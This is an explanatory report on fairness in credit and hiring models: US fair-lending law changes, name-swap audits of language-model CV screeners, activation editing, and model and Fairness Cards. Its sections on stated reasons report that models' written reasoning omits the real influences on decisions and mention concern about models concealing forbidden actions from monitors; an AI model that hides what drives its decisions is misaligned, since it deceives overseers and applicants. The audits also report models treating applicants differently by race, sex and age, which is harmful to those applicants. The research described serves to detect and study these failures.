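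Some of the extra approvals were mistakes. The false approval rate for black and Hispanic applicants rose by 7 to 16 percentage points, and a loan the borrower cannot repay can harm both borrower and lender. The cut-off also stayed at 20%, so a method that lowered everyone's predicted risk would have increased approvals in both groups. Lenders would have to weigh the harm from mistaken approvals, and FinRegLab notes that regulators had never said how much accuracy a lender must give up for a fairer model.

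Automated methods also raise a legal problem because many of them use data on race during training, and the law forbids lenders to treat applicants differently by race. According to FinRegLab, some lenders dealt with this by letting their compliance staff, but not the developers who built the original model, use the methods. When the companies had to search on the second dataset without information on race, they could still find fairer models, but the ranking measure fell by about one or two more points.

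### What the law requires now

Lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons for denying credit, even when they use complex models, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) no longer has published guidance on testing the software that produces those reasons. In a 2022 circular, the CFPB told lenders that they must validate any method they use to explain complex models, but it did not specify how. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists that circular, and another on the proper use of sample forms, as withdrawn on 12 May 2025.

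The rules on disparate impact changed much more. On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published amendments to Regulation B, which took effect on 21 July. According to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), the new text states that ECOA "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies", meaning the disparate-impact test. The sections on adverse action notices and record retention did not change. NCLC opposes the amendments and represents plaintiffs in one of the lawsuits against them.

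Intentional discrimination remains illegal, including the deliberate use of a neutral input as a proxy for race. But a lender whose model unintentionally disadvantages black applicants no longer breaches Regulation B, even if a fairer model would predict default equally well. The change removes an important federal reason to search for fairer models. Because treating applicants differently by race is still banned, lenders may also become more cautious about methods that use data on race.

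The CFPB mainly argues that ECOA's wording covers only intentional discrimination, and that a regulation must follow the statute even if people have relied on a different reading for decades. NCLC replies that congressional reports from the 1970s endorsed the effects test, and that Congress later amended the act several times without removing it. NCLC also compares ECOA's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics with the wording of the employment law under which the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in 1971.

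The Supreme Court has not decided whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims. In 2015 it allowed them under the Fair Housing Act, partly because that law refers to the consequences of actions as well as to intent. The legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026) covered the first challenge to the amendments. A later post on the blog argued that ECOA lacks the language that usually supports disparate-impact claims, and that the Court's conservative majority may well reject them.

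Lenders still face disparate-impact claims under other laws. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages and other loans secured on homes, although the federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation. For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, liability depends largely on state law. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as having strong laws, and New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be illegal there. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, also warns that state liability may remain. A national lender therefore still has reason to test its models and record its search for alternatives.

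The first lawsuit began on 27 May 2026 in a federal court in Washington, DC. The plaintiffs are two non-profit groups, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, and two companies, the consultancy BLDS and SolasAI, one of the seven vendors in the 2023 evaluation. SolasAI sells software for reducing discrimination in models, so it has a commercial interest in lenders continuing to look for discrimination. The plaintiffs argue that the CFPB misread the statute and broke the rules for making regulations, partly by failing to respond properly to public comments.

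*Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and an association of community development corporations in Massachusetts filed a second suit in that state on 29 October, also challenging the removal of the disparate-impact test. In the first case, the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the amendments while it considers them, and written arguments are due to continue until 12 January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the losing side to appeal and the dispute to reach the Supreme Court.

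## Language models that screen people: stated reasons and measured bias

An employer can screen applicants by giving a general-purpose language model their CVs and a few lines of instructions. The model replies with a decision and, if asked, a paragraph of reasons. These may read like the reasons in a credit denial, but no separate calculation links them to the decision. Researchers who changed only the names on CVs found that race and sex can alter a model's decision without appearing in its reasons.

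### Testing a model by changing the name

A counterfactual test changes only a protected characteristic, or a sign of it, and compares the outputs. For hiring, the tester copies a CV, gives each copy a name common in a different demographic group, and submits the copies with identical instructions. Economists have long run the same experiment on human recruiters. The test requires no labels and no access to the model beyond querying it.

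Choosing the names takes care because a name can also hint at class, education or nationality. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and sex, so that the results depend less on any one name. Other studies add pronouns, colleges or memberships. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) used several such signs at once and then asked four models which group each CV suggested. The models identified at least 98.5% of the Arab, Asian, black and Hispanic versions but only 48% of the Native American ones. They identified 8% of the white versions and answered that they could not tell for most of the rest. A test may therefore find no gap because the signs were too weak.

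Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, provide counts that show how the statistics work. They gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles for real US job advertisements. The profiles in each pair differed only in the name, and the model had to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in 22,628 pairs. It accepted only the white candidate in 953 pairs (b) and only the black candidate in 443 (c). With n pairs in total,

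gap = (b − c)/n = 510/24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

standard error = √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n = 0.155 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side, from 1.82 to 2.43 points. Gao and colleagues got the same interval by repeatedly resampling the job advertisements, which allows for the fact that each advertisement supplied four pairs. They also used McNemar's test, which looks only at the pairs with different answers:

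χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509²/1,396 = 186

If names made no difference, a value above 3.84 would arise by chance about 5% of the time.

Pairing makes the test much more precise because both candidates have the same qualifications. If the model had accepted about half of all candidates, comparing two separate sets of 24,024 people would have given a standard error of about 0.46 points, three times as large as with pairs. Even with pairs, a small test is weak evidence of bias. An employer that tried 100 pairs on GPT-3.5-turbo could expect different answers in about six of them, perhaps four favouring the white candidate and two the black candidate, and a fair model could easily produce the same result.

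Repetition also matters, because a language model usually picks each word partly at random and may answer the same request differently the next time. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Gao and colleagues set it to zero, so that the model always picked the most likely word, and made each request once. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) set it to 1 and ran each version of a request 20 times. The model had to choose between two candidates, so they put the altered candidate first in half of the runs in case the order affected the choice. Even with 20 runs, the standard error is about 11 percentage points for a candidate whom the model picks half the time, so most of the precision has to come from testing many CVs and jobs. Bone and colleagues used 760 pairings across 76 occupations.

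A counterfactual test can't replace a comparison of selection rates. A model that marks down career breaks may reject more women than men, yet pass a test that changes only names. Conversely, a model that accepts 50% of one group and 47% of the other because of their names would show bias in that test but pass the four-fifths rule, because its impact ratio is 0.94. The same three-point gap would fail the rule if the rates were 10% and 7%, a ratio of 0.70.

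### Realistic job details bring gaps back

Earlier researchers had found that a simple instruction not to discriminate could remove most of the gap. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this still worked when the request was more realistic. They used CVs from information technology workers and four instructions against bias, and averaged the results. In the simple version, the model received little beyond the CV and the instructions. The realistic version added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page.

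In the simple version of the test, the race gap was below two percentage points for all four open models shown. When details about Meta were added, the gap for one of them, Mistral Small 24B, rose from about 2 to 11 points in favour of black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across all the tests, gaps in interview rates reached 12 points and, where they appeared, favoured black over white candidates and women over men.

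The gaps stayed about the same size when the researchers deleted the phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds in Meta's description of its culture. Those phrases might otherwise have explained the direction of the gaps.

Other changes to the request had effects that would have been hard to predict. Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the race gap in the Meta version, but the gap returned when the researchers told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The researchers used an older Claude model for this condition because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. The open models still showed bias when names were removed, favouring CVs that listed an alumni network at Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically black, over CVs that listed Georgetown or Emory.

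An employer that tests a system with only a bare CV and a one-line instruction may therefore approve one that shows a large gap between demographic groups in real use. The test should include the exact text that the live system will send to the model. Karvonen and Marks's test was still simpler than real hiring because it typically left out detailed job descriptions.

### The audits of 2026

The newest audits disagree about which groups benefit. Two others are *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), which looked for influences that models do not mention in their reasoning, and *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), in which Kitahara and Yamaguchi of the Japanese company Recruit varied the wording of job advertisements.

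| Audit | Output tested | Race | Sex or age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Interview decision, 14 models | The 2023 model favoured white candidates by 2.1 points. Of 13 newer models, nine favoured black candidates by 0.4 to 3.0 points and four showed no clear gap | The 2023 model favoured men by 1.9 points. Of 12 newer models, ten favoured women by 0.2 to 5.8 points and two showed no clear gap |
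| Arcuschin and colleagues | Interview decision with reasoning, seven models | Five favoured black candidates by about 3 to 5 points | Five favoured women by about 3 to 5 points |
| Keita and colleagues | Salary estimate, five models | No consistent pattern | All five gave men higher estimates, by 1.0% to 2.8% |
| Bone and colleagues | Choice between two candidates, ten open models | Smaller role than age in unequal rejection | Later training moved callback rates 3.6 points against older applicants |
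| Kitahara and Yamaguchi | Recruiter's score, six open models | Subtly exclusionary wording in advertisements lowered non-white candidates' scores | Assertive wording lowered women's scores |

For interview decisions, most newer models slightly favour black and female candidates or show no clear gap. Two of the nine race gaps in favour of black candidates would not be statistically significant after correcting for testing 14 models. Gao and colleagues do not regard the reversal as progress, because a screener that favours either group still treats equally qualified people differently.

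The salary results favour men instead, possibly because they measure something different. Both studies tested DeepSeek models, though perhaps different versions. In one study, a DeepSeek model favoured women by 2.1 points when deciding whom to interview, and in the other, one gave men higher salary estimates. An employer that used the same model for both tasks could invite more women to interview but offer them lower salaries.

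Part of the salary gap comes from how people are described rather than from their names. In the main experiment, Keita and colleagues described men and women in stereotypical terms, such as "technical lead" for a man and "people manager" for a woman. They then swapped the descriptions on 300 CVs. Where the name, title and pronouns had a statistically detectable effect of their own, they accounted for a third to three-fifths of the gap. The rest came from the descriptions, which an employer might consider relevant to the job.

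Bone and colleagues compared base models, which are trained to predict text, with the same models after further training to follow instructions and give helpful answers. The further training made models better at choosing candidates whose skills and experience fitted the job, but in eight of the ten it also disadvantaged older applicants. The models' decisions also became more alike, and the share of applicants whom they consistently rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%, varying between 12.2% and 21.7% depending on race, sex and age. This resembles the systemic rejection that researchers studied at pymetrics, except that here the models came from ten different developers.

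New York's Local Law 144 requires bias testing for race and sex but not age, so a tester who did only what the law requires would miss the effect on older people. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening tools discriminated against older workers, as well as black applicants and women.

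None of these audits shows that the models choose well. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) created pairs of CVs in which one candidate was clearly better qualified, and many models could not consistently pick that candidate. When two candidates were equally qualified, the models often chose one anyway, even though they could abstain. The audits also leave out the strongest models of late 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

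### Why a written reason is not a record of the cause

Karvonen and Marks used keywords and a second model to search for mentions of race or sex in the written reasoning of models with clear gaps between groups. They found none. They then examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet, using its built-in reasoning, had changed its decision when the researchers changed the candidate's apparent race or sex. Its reasoning mentioned neither characteristic in any of these cases.

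A language model generates its reasoning like any other text, one word at a time, and each word depends on everything in the request, including the person's name. Training generally encourages plausible text and good answers, but doesn't ensure that the reasoning lists every influence on the answer. A name might make the model slightly more likely to write "limited but solid experience" than "solid but limited experience", and the decision may then follow from that phrase. In that case, the reasoning helps produce the decision but doesn't mention the name's influence.

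In one example, Arcuschin and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 two loan applications that were identical except for a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejected one, and its stated reason was the ratio of debt to income. It approved the other, which had the same ratio, with the explanation that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the debt. Each explanation is reasonable on its own, so the problem is visible only when the two are compared. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Its reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

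Researchers had seen similar behaviour earlier. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and wrote explanations that did not mention the pattern. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers added hints to questions. When the models used a hint, the long reasoning they wrote before answering mentioned it only 25% of the time on average for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

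In those experiments, the researchers chose in advance which influences to test. Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search for new ones. Their software has a language model read about 30 applications and suggest factors that might matter. It then writes two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without, and applies McNemar's test with a correction for the number of factors. It reports a factor if it significantly changes the tested model's decisions but appears in that model's reasoning in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. Besides bias by race and sex, the software found that some models favoured Spanish speakers for a job that did not require Spanish, and some favoured loan applications written in formal English.

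To check the method, the researchers instructed a model to apply 20 biases, sometimes secretly and sometimes openly. The software detected 85% of the secret biases and correctly ignored all the open ones. But it can find only factors that the first model suggests. A rewritten application may also differ in more ways than intended, and a quality check removed 42% of the candidate factors for this reason.

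Mentioning race or sex doesn't make a model's decision fair. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, but Grok still favoured black candidates in some of the hiring tests. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) found cases in which even logically correct reasoning ended in a biased answer.

Recruiters can still use the model's written reasons to catch factual errors, such as a claim that a candidate lacks a degree listed on her CV. To find out whether her name affected the decision, someone has to change the name and run the model again.

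### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research examines a model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally as it processes text. Karvonen and Marks used activations to reduce the gaps directly. They first ran open models on invented profiles labelled by race and sex, and recorded the average activations for each group. The difference between two groups' averages gave a direction, u, along which the model represented race or sex. While the model processed a real CV, they moved its activations, v, to the midpoint between the two groups, b:

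v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u is the CV's position along the direction. If the averages for the two groups were 2 and 6, the midpoint would be 4. A CV at 5.5 would move down by 1.5 and one at 2.5 would move up by 1.5, so both would end up at 4 and no longer differ along that direction. The researchers made this change at every layer of the model and for every word.

The gaps usually fell below one percentage point and always below 2.5. The change also reduced the gap between CVs that listed different colleges, although the researchers had found the direction for race using profiles that did not rely on colleges. Altering the model's representation of race altered its decisions, which is better evidence of the cause than any written explanation. The edited models scored between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points lower on a test of general knowledge.

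The researchers could not apply the method to GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini because editing activations requires access to the model's internals. Most employers using a commercial model can only query it, so they could not use the method either. The researchers also tested only black and white candidates, and only men and women. Each further characteristic, such as age or disability, would need its own direction and test.

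In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe a language model's activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. A better reconstruction requires a more informative description, but the training does not explicitly reward faithfulness. The descriptions can include traits that the language model has inferred about a user, such as gender. They could alert an auditor that a CV screener had inferred an applicant's sex from an anonymous CV. The auditor would still need a counterfactual test, or an edit like Karvonen and Marks's, to show whether the inference affected the decision.

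Anthropic used this tool when it examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved from trying to understand models fully towards work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Lindsey cites Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI's finding that problems are harder to detect from GPT-6 Astra's reasoning than from an earlier model's. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and use tools that read activations directly. The team is mainly concerned with misconduct by models, such as covering up forbidden actions, rather than discrimination. By December 2026, these tools could suggest what to test in a hiring system and help to explain a gap, but employers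 would still have to measure the gap from decisions.

### How the test itself changes the result

In *Position*, Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) show how much a result can depend on the tester's choices. They used the same model throughout, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and asked it to write about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations. They made four kinds of request, each with five wordings, and counted how often the text contained stereotypical keywords. The table gives the highest rate among the four groups.

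| Request | Highest rate for any group |
|---|---|
| Describe a job applicant | 6.5% |
| Continue a story | 23% |
| List the points of a workplace incident | 13% |
| Write a personnel memo | 4% |

An auditor who raises an alarm above 5% would pass the model on memos and fail it on the other three. With stories, all four groups exceed 5%. Each rate comes from only 200 texts, so the difference between memos (8 texts) and job applicants (13 texts) could easily be chance, but the difference between memos and stories could not. The four groups looked almost identical when averaged over all the requests, much as pooled results concealed the gaps at pymetrics.

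Randomness also affected the outcome. A random seed is a number that fixes a model's random choices so that the same settings can reproduce the same text. When the researchers changed only the seed and kept the requests the same, the highest rate ranged from 9.4% to 12.5%. An auditor with a limit of 10% or 12% could therefore have reached either verdict, depending on the seed. Making the model's word choice more random raised the rate slightly.

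Refusals are another source of error, because testers often discard them as missing data. Suppose a model advances 45 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, but refuses to assess ten of the women and none of the men. If the tester leaves out the refusals, women's selection rate is 50% and men's is 45%, so the model seems to favour women. If the tester includes them, both rates are 45%, even though the model refused to assess only women. The experiment with Qwen produced almost no refusals. However, Vladimirova and colleagues cite Khorramrouz and Levy, who found that models' refusal rates varied with the gender, nationality, religion or sexual orientation of the group a request concerned.

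### What a Fairness Card would record

Vladimirova and colleagues at the advertising company Criteo propose a short document called a Fairness Card to accompany any claim about the fairness of a generative model. It has eight required fields. The right-hand column shows what each might contain for a CV screener.

| Field | Possible entry for a CV screener |
|---|---|
| Model and system | Version, date of the training data, and how the product differs from the underlying model |
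| Intended use | First screening for office jobs, but not final hiring decisions |
| Harms considered | Rejecting qualified people, stereotyped summaries and unequal refusals |
| Groups | Race, sex and their combinations, and the names used to signal them |
| Test procedure | Exact requests and rewordings, temperature, seeds, number of runs and treatment of refusals |
| Measures and limits | Gap in paired decisions, the largest acceptable gap and the reason for that limit |
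| Corrections | Instructions against bias or edits to activations, and their side effects |
| Monitoring | When to repeat the test and how to record changes |

The test procedure is the most important addition, because other documents often leave it out. With the procedure, a second tester could repeat Gao and colleagues' experiment or check whether a company had chosen the one kind of request its model passes. The card covers the whole system the public uses, including its standing instructions and safety filters, since these can change the results even if the underlying model stays the same.

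Vladimirova and colleagues say the card standardises only what people disclose, not what counts as fair, in response to the possible objection that it would encourage box-ticking. They acknowledge that a developer could still choose requests that make its model look good, and that the card does not directly solve unfairness in decisions about jobs or credit. An employer using the card for hiring would also need real selection rates and evidence that the model identifies good candidates, and independent testers would need to try requests that the developer did not choose.

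### Benchmarks and updates

Developers often test models on standard sets of questions called benchmarks. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) uses short scenes involving people from different groups. For example, it describes a grandfather and grandson and asks which of them struggled with a phone. Some versions don't include enough information to tell, and the right answer is that it can't be determined. Choosing the grandfather in those versions suggests that the model relied on a stereotype. Other versions include the answer, to test whether the model uses the evidence even when that evidence contradicts the stereotype.

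Testers can use BBQ to detect this habit with little effort, and to compare models if they all run it the same way. Vladimirova and colleagues found that developers' reports often give too little detail for others to run a test the same way. Benchmarks can also contain faults. The questions in StereoSet, another benchmark, include grammatical errors, and *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* found that models sometimes rejected an answer because of its grammar.

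A good BBQ score is weak evidence about hiring, where the model usually has to accept or reject a candidate and cannot answer that there is too little information. Keita and colleagues cite a study by Sorokovikova and colleagues that found negligible bias in answers to a benchmark but pronounced bias in advice on salary negotiations. A model with a high score still needs testing with the employer's own instructions, jobs and typical CVs, and a low score is a good reason to investigate.

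Even a thorough test applies only to the version tested. In Gao and colleagues' audit, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white candidates by 2.12 points, GPT-4o-mini favoured black candidates by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap. If an employer tested GPT-3.5-turbo and later switched to GPT-4o-mini, its report would be accurate for the old model but wrong about the direction of bias in the new one. Bias also varied with model size as well as age. Of two Llama models that Meta released four months apart, the smaller favoured black candidates by 3.01 points, while the larger showed no clear gap.

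Employers should therefore keep the CV pairs, instructions and settings from each test and rerun them whenever the model, its instructions or its safety filters change. Gao and colleagues' race test required 48,048 one-word answers from each model, so software can repeat it without new data or human reviewers. Vladimirova and colleagues recommend publishing the change in results with each update. They also warn that some providers alter their models without explaining what changed, which makes earlier results impossible to reproduce. An employer can reduce this risk by choosing a provider that offers fixed versions and gives notice before withdrawing them.

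## Model cards and other documents developers publish

Fairness Cards are one of several kinds of short standard documents that developers publish with their datasets, models and products. Most of these documents explain how developers built a model, but many leave out how well it works for different groups of people, and few include enough information for an outsider to check the results.

### What each format records

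Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018, modelled on the sheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components. In a datasheet, a dataset's creators explain why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, which uses suit it and who maintains it. A lender's datasheet, for example, should mention that the data cover only people who received loans.

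Mitchell and colleagues introduced model cards in 2019 to describe trained models. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) lists the sections of the model card template, which include intended and out-of-scope uses, training and test data, metrics, decision thresholds and ethical considerations. The template also covers results for single factors, such as sex, and for combinations, such as sex and age.

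FactSheets, which IBM researchers proposed at about the same time, describe an AI service across its lifecycle. System cards cover a whole product, such as a chatbot with its standing instructions and safety filters. *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compares these formats. According to the paper, FactSheets take substantial resources to write and maintain, while system cards are good at drawing attention to social risks but are mostly qualitative, which makes products hard to compare.

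*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a format for describing how auditors examined a system. An audit card records who the auditors were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. Auditors should also justify their choices, state their assumptions and limitations, and say what would make the results out of date, such as further training of the model. Developers can put this information in a model card or system card instead of a separate document.

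### A filled card for a loan model

This fragment describes an invented bank's model.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version and owner | Version 3.2, in use since 2 March 2026. Owner: A. Khan, head of credit risk |
| Intended use | Deciding applications for personal loans up to £10,000. Not for mortgages, business loans or setting interest rates |
| Prediction | Three or more missed payments within 18 months |
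| Fairness metric | False positive rate, because a false positive denies a loan to someone who would have repaid it. Chosen on 12 January, before testing |
| Largest acceptable gap | Five percentage points between any two groups |
| Explanation method | Shapley values, with applicants who only just qualified as the baseline. Fidelity test results attached |
| Known limits | Tested only on people who received loans. Few women under 30. No data on ethnicity |
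| Evidence | Test code, data snapshot and full results, each with a version number |
| Decision, 16 February | A. Khan: loan officers will review every refusal until the bank has tested more women under 30 |
| Next test | 1 September 2026, or sooner if the model, cut-off or data changes |

The card also gives results for past borrowers who repaid their loans.

| Group | Repaid | Model would have refused | False positive rate | 95% confidence interval |
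|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, 30 or over | 4,000 | 400 | 10.0% | 9.1% to 10.9% |
| Women, 30 or over | 3,500 | 385 | 11.0% | 10.0% to 12.0% |
| Men under 30 | 900 | 126 | 14.0% | 11.7% to 16.3% |
| Women under 30 | 150 | 27 | 18.0% | 11.9% to 24.1% |

If the card compared only men and women, it would show rates of 10.7% and 11.3%, and the bank would have little reason to look further. Dividing each sex by age shows that the model would have refused 18% of the women under 30 who repaid, compared with 10% of the older men.

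The test included only 150 women under 30, so the four-point gap between them and young men could easily be due to chance. With groups of this size, a gap would need to be about six points to be statistically significant. Ferrara proposes calculating the smallest gap that a test could detect for each group. Readers would then know when a test was too small to reveal a problem.

An examiner with the code and data can recalculate the rates and check the version numbers to confirm that the bank tested the model it now uses. Amsterdam could not fully reproduce its own results for Smart Check, partly because it had not kept such records. A bank can publish the counts and let a regulator see the rest, including the borrowers' files it can't make public.

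The date next to the metric indicates that the bank chose the metric before seeing any results. Someone could enter a false date, so a log that automatically records each change is stronger evidence. The card also names the person who had to respond when the largest gap, eight points, exceeded the bank's limit. Without a limit and someone responsible for enforcing it, the bank could publish the same table and do nothing about the gap.

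### How an internal audit produces the documents

Raji and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, describe an internal audit in five stages, each of which produces its own documents.

1. In scoping, the auditors review the intended use and the people it could harm. At the bank, they would ask whether missed payments are a fair measure of failure to repay.
2. In mapping, they identify who built the system and who it affects, interview staff and list ways it could fail.
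3. In artifact collection, they use a checklist to gather the datasheets, model cards and other records that the developers should have kept. Gaps in these records may themselves be a finding.
4. In testing, they try to make the system fail and rank the risks by likelihood and severity.
5. In reflection, they compare the results with the organisation's principles, draw up a plan to fix the problems, and compile a history of the design. Managers can then decide whether to release the system.

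This order helps with fairness testing because the auditors identify possible harms before they see any results. Internal auditors can also see records that outsiders may never get. But they work for the organisation they are examining, which may ignore their findings or keep them private, so the framework complements outside audits rather than replacing them.

### How complete published cards are

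In 2024, Liang and colleagues published an analysis of 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. Fewer than half of the models had a card, and developers rarely filled in the sections on limitations and environmental impact, according to *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026).

Newer audits find similar gaps. *AdaQE-CG* (Zhang, Sattari and colleagues, 2026) analysed 123,013 model cards from August 2025 for models with an associated scientific paper. The sections on safety, ethics and performance were almost empty. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 cards. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 60% covered bias and fairness, often superficially, and about 20% covered interpretability.

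Detailed cards for popular models have gaps too. Toma and colleagues started with the 1,000 most popular models on Hugging Face and selected 48 detailed cards in English. Of these, 44 had no results for combinations of factors, 45 had no decision threshold, and 14 had no results for single factors. Some of the missing thresholds are reasonable, because the sample included models that generate images or transcribe speech, which have no such threshold to report. The missing results for combinations of factors are harder to justify, since a transcription model may, for example, work worse for older women with a regional accent.

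*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) examined AI bills of materials generated from Hugging Face pages. These machine-readable lists of a model's components and documentation had all the required fields, but information on limitations and responsible use was often weak or missing.

A developer's transparency score also depends heavily on what the scorers count. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Mamirov and colleagues, however, put xAI among the best companies, at about 80%. They gave 45% of the marks to safety tests and critical risks, whereas 34 of the index's indicators concern the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing power. Fairness and bias tests count for only 3% in Mamirov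 and colleagues' scheme, so a developer could leave them out and still score 97%.

The index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues changed many of the indicators and added new companies, so the two averages are not directly comparable. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

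### What system cards report about bias and explanations

The 2025 system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 include scores on BBQ, the benchmark that uses short scenes to test for stereotypes. Mamirov and colleagues describe OpenAI's card as the most extensive on safety tests, including tests for deception and biological risk, and Anthropic's reporting on Claude 4.5 as the most detailed about the whole system, including studies of the model's internals. They highlight the sections on training data, architecture, sustainability and safety in Google's documentation for Gemini 3.

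An employer that wants to use the model to screen CVs would still have to run its own tests, and a study of the model's internals does not explain why a particular applicant was rejected.

Outsiders may also be unable to check the published scores. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually disclose a wide range of evaluations but often omit details that others would need to reproduce them. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. BBQ's questions are public, so a model trained on them could get a misleadingly good score.

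Reports on advanced models also give little information about the people who tested them. Staufer and colleagues reviewed 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, written by developers and outside organisations. Only seven specified the auditors' access or resources. Three covered conflicts of interest, contracts or how the organisation selected auditors, and even these mostly discussed the people hired for human comparison. No report stated what would make its results out of date.

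### Why cards stay blank or go out of date

Heger and colleagues (2022) interviewed 14 machine learning practitioners at a large technology company and had them answer questions from the datasheet template. The practitioners' usual documentation was ad hoc, and they struggled to judge what someone unfamiliar with their data would need to know. They also did not connect the questions with responsible AI, which was the main reason for asking them. They wanted documentation to fit into their existing tools and be automatic where possible.

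Filling in a model card may be easier than doing the work it reports. In Yang, Kim and Yoon (2026), *PASTA*, 12 practitioners took an average of 28 minutes to complete a structured model card, which they found mentally demanding but useful for thinking about their system's design. Collecting data on protected groups and running bias tests would take much longer, and a developer who has not done this work will have little to enter under fairness.

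Mamirov and colleagues also blame commercial pressure, since detailed documentation takes time and can reveal trade secrets. The relevant facts are often spread across engineering, safety and communications teams. Developers rarely update a model's card after major changes to the model. According to expert interviews by Staufer and colleagues, some writers of evaluation reports leave out details about the auditors because they lack time or think the technical details are enough.

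Developers also lack a common format. Mamirov and colleagues found usage information under 97 different headings. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) compares Hugging Face cards with a proposed standard from September 2025 that has templates for datasets and models.

Yang, Wen and colleagues suggest that developers start with the fields that other projects fill in most often. This reduces the work needed to reach a typical level of detail. However, it would leave fairness results until late because so many projects neglect them, and the researchers say their weights do not measure importance. A bank should start with the facts that could change its decision to use the model.

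### Do these documents change decisions?

A small experiment by Boyd (2021) suggests that documentation can change what developers notice. She asked 23 machine learning engineers to think aloud while working with a deliberately problematic dataset. The 11 who had a datasheet raised ethical issues earlier and more often than the others. The experiment did not study the engineers at their workplaces, so it can't show whether datasheets would change the products they release.

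Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models whose cards were missing or sparse, and found that the additions were moderately associated with higher weekly downloads. Downloads don't show whether people chose models that suited their needs. *MetaGAI* (2026) cites a study by Crisan and colleagues in which interactive cards helped users understand how models behaved.

Reorganising the information may help too. Yang, Wen and colleagues showed 23 practitioners the original documentation for three models alongside a restructured version. The practitioners preferred the new version for quick understanding in 58 of 62 comparisons. But everyone saw the versions in the same order, and the study measured preferences rather than decisions. None of these studies tested whether a card stops an organisation from using a biased model.

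### Software that writes the cards

Language models can draft cards from a developer's papers and files. Toma and colleagues generated cards this way for the 48 models in their study and had other language models check the cards. The checkers found errors in only about 2% of all sections, but 22 of the 48 cards had at least one error. Those 22 cards had between one and three incorrect sections each, out of about 34.

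Most of the errors were mismatches with the cited sources, such as the wrong dataset size, and about a quarter were unsupported claims. Sometimes the sources conflicted. For the speech recognition model Whisper large-v3, the software took a figure of 80 audio channels from the paper, while the model's configuration file listed 128. The researchers did not check the errors themselves, and the language models had access only to the files each card cited, so the true error rate could be higher or lower.

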